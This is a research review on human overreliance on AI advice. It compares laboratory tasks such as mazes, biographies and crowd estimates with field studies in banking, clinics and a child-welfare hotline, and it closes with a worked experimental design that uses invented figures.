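The argument for studying real jobs is that people may behave differently when a decision matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that hotline workers might not treat a hypothetical call like a real allegation of abuse. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) identifies three sources of such differences: who chooses to take part, how artificial the setting is, and whether people know they are being studied. People under observation may care more about what the observer thinks and less about income or convenience. A hospital can't use a study of online workers judging biographies to measure how often its own staff will follow wrong advice.

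The argument for laboratory tasks is that behaviour in real jobs can have too many possible causes. A Kenyan clinician who ended a visit with a red alert unresolved might have missed the alert, acknowledged it without reading it, or read it and disagreed. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and an experimenter can vary the causes separately. Researchers can also build the exact situation a theory describes, as the maze experiments did by changing the effort needed to check the AI's answers while holding its accuracy constant.

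List, who has long promoted field experiments, argues that laboratory and field studies cannot replace each other because they measure different things. This is persuasive, and it suggests that proxy tasks are better for testing whether and why a particular change, such as making advice easier to check, affects behaviour than for estimating how often people overrely on AI at work.

Laboratory and field results may differ for reasons other than realism. List cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues that randomly assigned thousands of people to different designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. If results can vary that much between artificial tests of the same question, results from a laboratory and a clinic may differ for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

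### Asking the same question in both settings

The best evidence on whether laboratory results carry over to real jobs would come from studies that gave people the same AI advice in both settings and compared their reliance. Such studies are hard to find. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with an experiment at a large German savings bank. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest in personal loans and made initial choices. They then received advice either from an AI alone or from a banker who had seen the AI's recommendation and had the final say.

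Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. They followed it about as closely when the researchers described it as coming from a banker alone, so the effect probably did not come from a belief that people and AI work especially well together. A separate online experiment suggested that emotional trust in the human adviser was the likelier reason.

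The researchers designed the online experiment to investigate the cause of behaviour they had already seen at the bank, and it supports an explanation of that behaviour. They did not use it to predict how closely customers would follow advice. The bank study was also only partly natural, since customers invested money they had been given rather than their savings.

Economists have more direct evidence from outside AI. Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas compared laboratory and field estimates of how strongly co-workers' output affects a person's own, and found them comparable (Yirka 2015, Phys.org). They could find no earlier systematic comparison of more than a small number of studies, according to Pacific Standard's *Do Economics Experiments Have Anything to Do With Reality?* Their result shows that laboratory estimates can carry over to the field, but it concerns effort at work, not judgments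 about advice. The evacuation experiments suggest that simulations can also mislead, because few people followed a pointing robot in a simulation and everyone followed one in a real building.

Researchers could use Penda's clinics to test directly whether clinicians respond to AI advice in written cases as they do with real patients. They could take visits in which a clinician received a red alert, remove the patients' identifying details, and show the notes and alerts to other Penda clinicians as written cases. If those clinicians followed the advice about as often as their colleagues had during the visits, written cases would be a reasonable substitute for real visits in studying this tool. The researchers could then plant wrong alerts in the written cases and estimate overreliance without putting patients at risk.

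## The tasks compared: need, cost of error and difficulty

The tasks described so far differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them by their rates of overreliance. The table compares the features that determine what each task can measure.

| Task | Why people need help | Right without AI | AI right | Source of the AI's errors | Loss from accepting one wrong answer | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
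| Fat content of meals | Knowledge | 46% | 75% | Planted | None | Correct decisions when the AI erred |
| Mazes | Effort | 83.5% | 80% | Planted | None, except 1 or 50 cents in one study | Wrong suggestions accepted |
| Biographies | Accuracy | 34 to 93% where the AI erred, otherwise unknown | 74% | Real, selected | 1 penny | Agreement with wrong advice |
| Logic questions | Accuracy | 36% | 50% by design | Planted | About 3 cents | Switches to the advice |
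| Jars of beans | Accuracy | Off by 46% on average | One estimate in five was good | Planted | About 3 cents | Weight of advice |
| Diagrams | No reward without the tool | Not possible | 50 to 90% | Planted | The price paid, under 50 cents | Bids for the tool |
| Film details | Knowledge | About 28% | Almost never | Real, on questions chosen to cause them | 10 cents, plus a missed 10 cents | Abstaining and correct answers |
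| Mushrooms | Knowledge | Not measured | Depended on the photographs chosen | Real, selected | A worse result in a game | Correct decisions |
| Robot and fire alarm | A quick way out | Not measured | Not applicable | Staged | None, but apparent danger | Share who followed |
| Physicians' written cases | Knowledge | Not measured | 3 of 6 cases | Planted | No money | Diagnostic score |
| Consultants' business case | Effort | 84.5% | Wrong on the only case | Real, on a case designed to cause them | A chance of recognition at work | Correct recommendations |
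| Gig drivers' schedules | Knowledge of demand | Not measured | Unknown | Real | Earnings | Continued use |
| Child-welfare hotline | Effort and accuracy | Not measured | Most scores nearly correct | Software fault | Harm to a child or family | Calls investigated |

### Need without cost, and cost without a choice

In the meal experiments, people had a strong need for help but lost nothing if they made a mistake. The diagram experiment put participants' money at risk, but they had no way to earn the reward without the tool.

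People didn't know the answers to the film questions and faced real losses for errors, but the AI that Marcoccia and colleagues used was less accurate than people working alone. People can badly need an answer without needing a particular AI. Experimenters therefore can't infer need from the difficulty of the questions alone and have to compare how people perform with and without the AI.

Because currencies and rates of pay differ, losses are easier to compare as the time a participant would have to work at the basic rate to earn the lost amount. A missed bonus was worth about 3 seconds of work in the low-bonus mazes, 5 in the biographies, 15 in the logic questions and 150 in the high-bonus mazes. Only the high-bonus mazes gave participants much reason to stop and check.

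Mistakes in the real jobs had real consequences, but researchers don't know how often the drivers or hotline workers would have been right alone. They know this for the consultants, who had their standing at work to protect, but GPT-4 was wrong on the only case the consultants saw. The mazes with a 50-cent bonus come closest to combining a need for help, a noticeable loss and a known solo accuracy, although that accuracy, 83.5 percent, is an average over all three maze sizes.

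The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy alone can hide reliance on advice. Bo and colleagues found that people moved their estimates of the beans towards the chatbot's in about 80 percent of cases. Yet their average error barely changed, from 45.7 percent before the advice to 47.0 percent after it, because the effects of good and bad advice cancelled out.

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 papers on human-AI decision making and found that 67.7 percent of studies did not specify how risky their task was. Researchers who vary the risk sometimes change only the story they tell participants. In an experiment by Guttman and colleagues, described in the review, participants decided which requests to run software on company computers they should approve. One version told them that a malicious hacker was targeting them, while the low-stakes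 version promised a party invitation for good performance.

Readers can also disagree about the stakes of a story. The review lists nutrition tasks under high-stakes domains in its table but describes one of them as low-risk in its text.

### Four ways for a question to be hard

Researchers use the word "difficulty" for at least four different things.

| Kind of difficulty | Why the question is hard | What would make it easier | How to measure it |
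|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | The answer is clear once found, but finding it takes long work | More time or a shortcut | Time people take alone |
| Ambiguity | Several answers look plausible, however long one works | More evidence | Disagreement among people working alone |
| Lack of knowledge | The person is missing a fact or skill | Learning it or looking it up | Gap between people with and without the knowledge |
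| Perceived difficulty | The person expects it to be hard | Experience with the task | Ratings or predictions |

Large mazes are hard because they take effort, the harder biographies because they are ambiguous, and film details because people may not know them. Someone who remembers Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* can answer at once, but someone who has never seen the film can't work it out. Many real decisions are hard in several of these ways. A physician may have to read a long file, lack experience of a rare disease and still face two plausible diagnoses.

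People's knowledge of a task also affects whether explanations help. In a two-task experiment by Wang and Yin, cited by Zhang and colleagues, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction led to more appropriate reliance only in the task people knew more about.

Perceived difficulty can differ from the difficulty an experimenter intended. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how many attempts they would need to get each diagram right. The number generally rose with the diagram's complexity, but participants thought one diagram was easier than another with fewer boxes, possibly because the smaller one contained a loop. Perceived difficulty may also affect reliance more than objective complexity does. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2017 study by Parkes found that people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, but not when it was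 objectively more complex.

The same question can also take more effort for some people than for others. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured their participants' "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. They expected this trait to affect how much explanations helped in hard mazes, but found no clear evidence that it did. In medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations made less difference to people with high scores.

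A single complexity score can't capture all this. Salimzadeh and colleagues adapted a framework by Robert Wood that counts the pieces of information in a task, the steps it requires and any changes in either during the task. They gave the meal experiments 3 pieces of information, 24 steps and no changes. Their rules count every item as a step, so each of the 24 plates is one step.

By these rules, a session of 15 hard mazes has half as many steps as a session of 30 easier ones, and an obvious biography would get the same score as an ambiguous one. The rules also count an explanation as extra information that makes a task more complex, even though a highlighted path made large mazes easier to check. The scores describe how much material a session contains better than they predict which items people will get wrong. Still, few researchers had considered complexity at all, and Salimzadeh and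 colleagues name only three studies that did so when designing their tasks.

### Why a path helped on hard mazes and words on easy biographies

On hard mazes, highlighting a path cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions from 67 to 27 percent. On hard biographies, people agreed with wrong advice about three-quarters of the time, with or without highlighted words. Highlights seemed to help with easy biographies. On easy mazes, people accepted almost no wrong suggestions, with or without the highlighted path.

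The difference between effort and ambiguity may explain these results. Finding the exit of a large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it crosses a wall. They can tell that the suggested exit is wrong without knowing the right one. The path also saves more work in larger mazes.

Highlighted words show what influenced a classifier, but readers can judge them only if they have their own answer. One of the easy biographies mentioned a man's interest in reconstructive surgery and neurosurgery, but the AI predicted "physician". A reader who recognises that the man is a surgeon can dismiss highlights on words that aren't about surgery. One of the hard biographies described a doctoral student with a master's degree in sociology who studied how people form relationships online. The AI predicted "professor", and the dataset's answer was "psychologist".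 Highlights on "research interests" might show why the AI chose an academic profession, but the reader couldn't use them to check whether "professor" was right.

This is an interpretation, although Zhang and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of difficulty and also explain their result by what people can verify. Neither experiment varied both effort and ambiguity. The maze explanations were also perfect, and maze participants had practised with feedback. The contrast on easy items may mean little, because there were almost no errors to prevent on easy mazes and only three easy biographies.

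In one task that could test the interpretation, participants open a folder of one-sentence notes about a fictional person and choose that person's profession from five options. The experimenter varies the effort by changing the number of notes. In clear folders, one note, such as a hospital rota that names the person as the operating surgeon, proves the answer. The experimenter makes a folder ambiguous by deleting that note, so the right answer stays the same but nothing in the folder proves it.

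Some participants would see the AI's answer alone. Others would also see an explanation, either a link to the note that best supports the answer or highlights on the words that influenced it. If the interpretation is right, the explanations should reduce overreliance.

| Folder | Link to a note | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Short and clear | A little | A little |
| Long and clear | A lot | Hardly at all |
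| Ambiguous, short or long | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

In a clear folder, a link to a note that doesn't support the answer would expose a mistake much as a path through a wall does. The most important comparison is between long, clear folders and long, ambiguous ones. Suppose links reduce the acceptance of wrong advice from 60 to 30 percent in the clear folders but only from 60 to 55 percent in the ambiguous ones. The experimenter would need about 120 independent answers in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between these two reductions. If links helped equally in both kinds of folder, the interpretation would be wrong.

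### Counting crowds

In other tasks too, people rely more on advice when questions are harder. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments, all with two-stage answering, in which about 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people, and the easy pictures were enlarged corners of the hard ones.

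In the first experiment, the weight of advice was 0.15 higher for hard pictures than for easy ones, or 0.08 higher in a model with more controls. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. This label made a smaller difference. In all three experiments, the algorithm label increased the weight of advice by about 0.04 more on hard pictures than on easy ones.

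In the first two experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always the true number, so the extra weight people gave it on hard pictures brought their estimates closer to that number. Adopting the advice fully was the best strategy, but the researchers excluded 14 people from the first experiment for always doing so or for always ignoring the advice.

The third experiment is more informative about overreliance, because half of the advice was double the true number. People gave accurate advice about 0.11 more weight than inflated advice, but the difference was 0.146 smaller for hard pictures than for easy ones. They seem to have recognised bad advice mainly when the crowd was small. An estimate of 30 is visibly wrong for a picture of 15 people, but 10,000 may look as plausible as the true number for a picture of 5,000.

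Anyone could count 5,000 heads with enough time. But participants in the first experiment earned $1.50, plus $0.50 if they were among the most accurate fifth, so nobody had a good reason to count. A question with a clear answer becomes as hard to verify as an ambiguous one when checking takes more work than people are willing to do.

### When relying more on hard questions is sensible

Greater reliance on hard questions is often the best policy. Suppose that a person's estimates and the advice are both right on average and that their errors are independent. The most accurate combination then gives the advice a weight of

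(person's error)² / ((person's error)² + (advice's error)²)

where each error is a standard deviation, a measure of how far the estimates typically fall from the truth. If both are typically off by 2 on a small crowd, the best weight is 0.5. If the person is off by 1,000 on a large crowd and the advice by 500, the best weight is 0.8.

The same is true of multiple-choice questions. The next table describes a hypothetical participant who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Each question has four options, and the participant's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones.

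| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right alone | 95% | 40% |
| AI right | 85% | 70% |
| Best policy | Ignore the AI | Always follow it |
| Accuracy with that policy | 95% | 70% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 2% | 100% |

This participant makes the best possible use of the AI at both difficulty levels, yet their measured overreliance rises from 2 percent on the easier questions to 100 percent on the hard ones. If they ignored the AI on hard questions, their overreliance there would fall to 20 percent, but their accuracy would also fall, from 70 to 40 percent.

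*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, a simulation without human participants, uses a second measure to deal with this problem. "Regret" is how much worse a choice is, on average, than the best one available. Suppose an AI's answer is right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent. A partly right answer loses half a point and a wrong one loses a full point. If accepting the answer unchecked is the best choice, the average overreliance is

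0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.15

although regret is zero. On hard tasks, the simulated users had an overreliance of 0.280 with a poor AI and 0.119 with a good one. But their regret was only 0.167 with the poor AI and 0.441 with the good one. The poor AI's mistakes cost them less than the overreliance figure suggests, because they would have done badly alone as well. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they show that the two measures can diverge, not how real people behave.

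### People misjudge how much help they need

A person deciding whether to use an AI can judge only by the benefit they expect, which may be far from the actual benefit. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (May 2026) reports three studies of this with 2,691 people. The 24 tasks took less than five minutes each and included naming an Olympic medallist and adding 27 and 56.

In one study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and about 1,000 did them, either alone or with a chatbot. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier version of each task, it slowed people down, from 60.2 seconds to 70.2. The predictions were quite accurate for people working alone, but those using the chatbot took about twice as long as predicted. Just writing the prompts took longer than the whole task had been expected to take.

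A mistake about time can also lead people to accept a less accurate AI. At $12 an hour, 55.7 seconds are worth 18.6 cents and 7.5 seconds are worth 2.5 cents. Suppose someone would be right 90 percent of the time alone and earns 50 cents for each correct answer. By the equation that Holstein and colleagues derived, the real saving justifies accepting the advice of an AI that is right at least 85 percent of the time:

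0.90 − 2.5/50 = 0.85

With the expected saving, the threshold falls to 53 percent:

0.90 − 18.6/50 = 0.53

An observer might think the person trusted the AI's accuracy too much, when the real cause of their choice was a wrong belief about speed.

Using the chatbot did not correct this belief. After two tasks in which they had to use AI help, people chose the chatbot for 44.5 percent of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7 percent after working alone on two tasks. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. However, the researchers did not vary the incentives, and some people used the chatbot only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. The results are therefore better evidence of when people turn to an AI than of whether they accept its mistakes.

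### Agreement compared with unaided mistakes

Harder questions also produce more agreement by accident, because more people make the AI's mistake on their own. Suppose that in each of two tasks, people give the AI's wrong answer half of the time. Without AI, 10 percent of people make the same mistake in one task and 45 percent do in the other. By the correction already used for the biographies, the share of the other people whom the advice misled is

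with a 10 percent baseline: (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 44 percent

with a 45 percent baseline: (0.50 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 9 percent

The two tasks had the same rate of agreement, but the advice did about five times as much harm in the task with the lower baseline.

For the biographies, the models that Zhang and colleagues report also give corrected shares for medium items and for people who saw highlights.

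| Biographies | Same mistake without AI | Misled by advice alone | Misled by advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 18% | 9% |
| Medium | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| Hard | 51% | 46% | 52% |

Highlights still seem to help on easy items and not on hard ones, though the evidence for this remains as weak as before.

Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report how often people working alone chose the AI's wrong exit, but the maze result would probably hold after correcting for this. If people solved 60 percent of hard mazes alone and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong exits, they would pick the AI's wrong exit 13 percent of the time. The corrected share would then be 62 percent without an explanation and 16 percent with a highlighted path, so the path would still make a large difference.

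### A worked design

An experimenter might apply these points to the folders of notes as follows. This version uses only clear folders and tests whether a link to the supporting note reduces overreliance. All figures are invented.

To measure accuracy without AI, the experimenter writes 40 folders and runs a pilot in which 50 people work through them alone, for the same bonus as in the main experiment. For a folder that 80 percent of people get right, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 people, compared with 12 points with the dozen volunteers who tested the biographies. The experimenter keeps ten short folders that people get right 90 percent of the time, ten medium ones at 80 percent and ten long ones at 70 percent. Each note appears as an image, which makes it harder to paste the folder into a chatbot, and opens with a click, so the software can record how much people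 read.

The simulated AI is as accurate as people are on each of the three kinds of folder (90, 80 and 70 percent), so its main benefit is the effort it saves. If it were equally accurate on all three, it would outperform people on long folders, which would give them a second reason to follow it there.

The AI's errors should be spread across difficulty levels, with each participant seeing one wrong answer on the short folders, two on the medium ones and three on the long ones. The experimenter rotates the errors so that every folder carries wrong advice for some participants and right advice for others. This keeps a few unusual folders from producing the result by themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly divided the AI's errors about equally among mazes with short, medium and long solutions. The wrong answer should be an option that few people chose in the pilot but that doesn't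 look absurd.

Participants earn $12 an hour plus a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer, so each error loses them 50 cents. Reading a note takes 3 seconds, and checking a linked note against the AI's answer takes 5. If the linked note doesn't support the answer, the participant reads the whole folder.

| Folder | Notes | Most that checking can earn | Cost of reading everything | Cost of checking with a link |
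|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 5 cents | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Medium | 10 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 4 cents |
| Long | 20 | 15 cents | 20 cents | 8 cents |

Without a link, reading everything is worthwhile for short folders but not for long ones. With a link, checking is worthwhile for all three, so links should reduce overreliance most on long folders. Checking would never be worthwhile with a 1-cent bonus and always be worthwhile with a $1.50 bonus, so neither would test the prediction. A 50-cent bonus is expensive, at about $12 per participant, but the experimenter can save money by using fewer folders instead of cutting the bonus so much that mistakes cost participants almost nothing.

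Participants first practise alone and with the AI, learning after each folder whether they were right. They then estimate how accurate the AI is and how much time it saves them. If these estimates are far off, the experimenter knows that participants are responding to a different need for the AI from the one the task was designed to create.

**Include a group without AI.** One hundred people do the main task alone, 100 see the AI's answers and 100 see the answers with links. Nobody has to give a first answer before seeing the advice, because that might make them more careful. The group without AI shows how often people make the same mistakes unaided. Suppose that on long folders, 8 percent of their answers match the AI's planted errors, compared with 60 percent in the group with advice and 25 percent in the group with links. The advice then misled

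without links: (0.60 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 57 percent

with links: (0.25 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 18 percent

The experimenter also compares the groups on folders where the AI was right, to check whether the links made people reject good advice. If the group without AI is as accurate and as fast as the people who had it, participants had no reason to rely on the AI, and the experimenter should write longer folders before running the study again.
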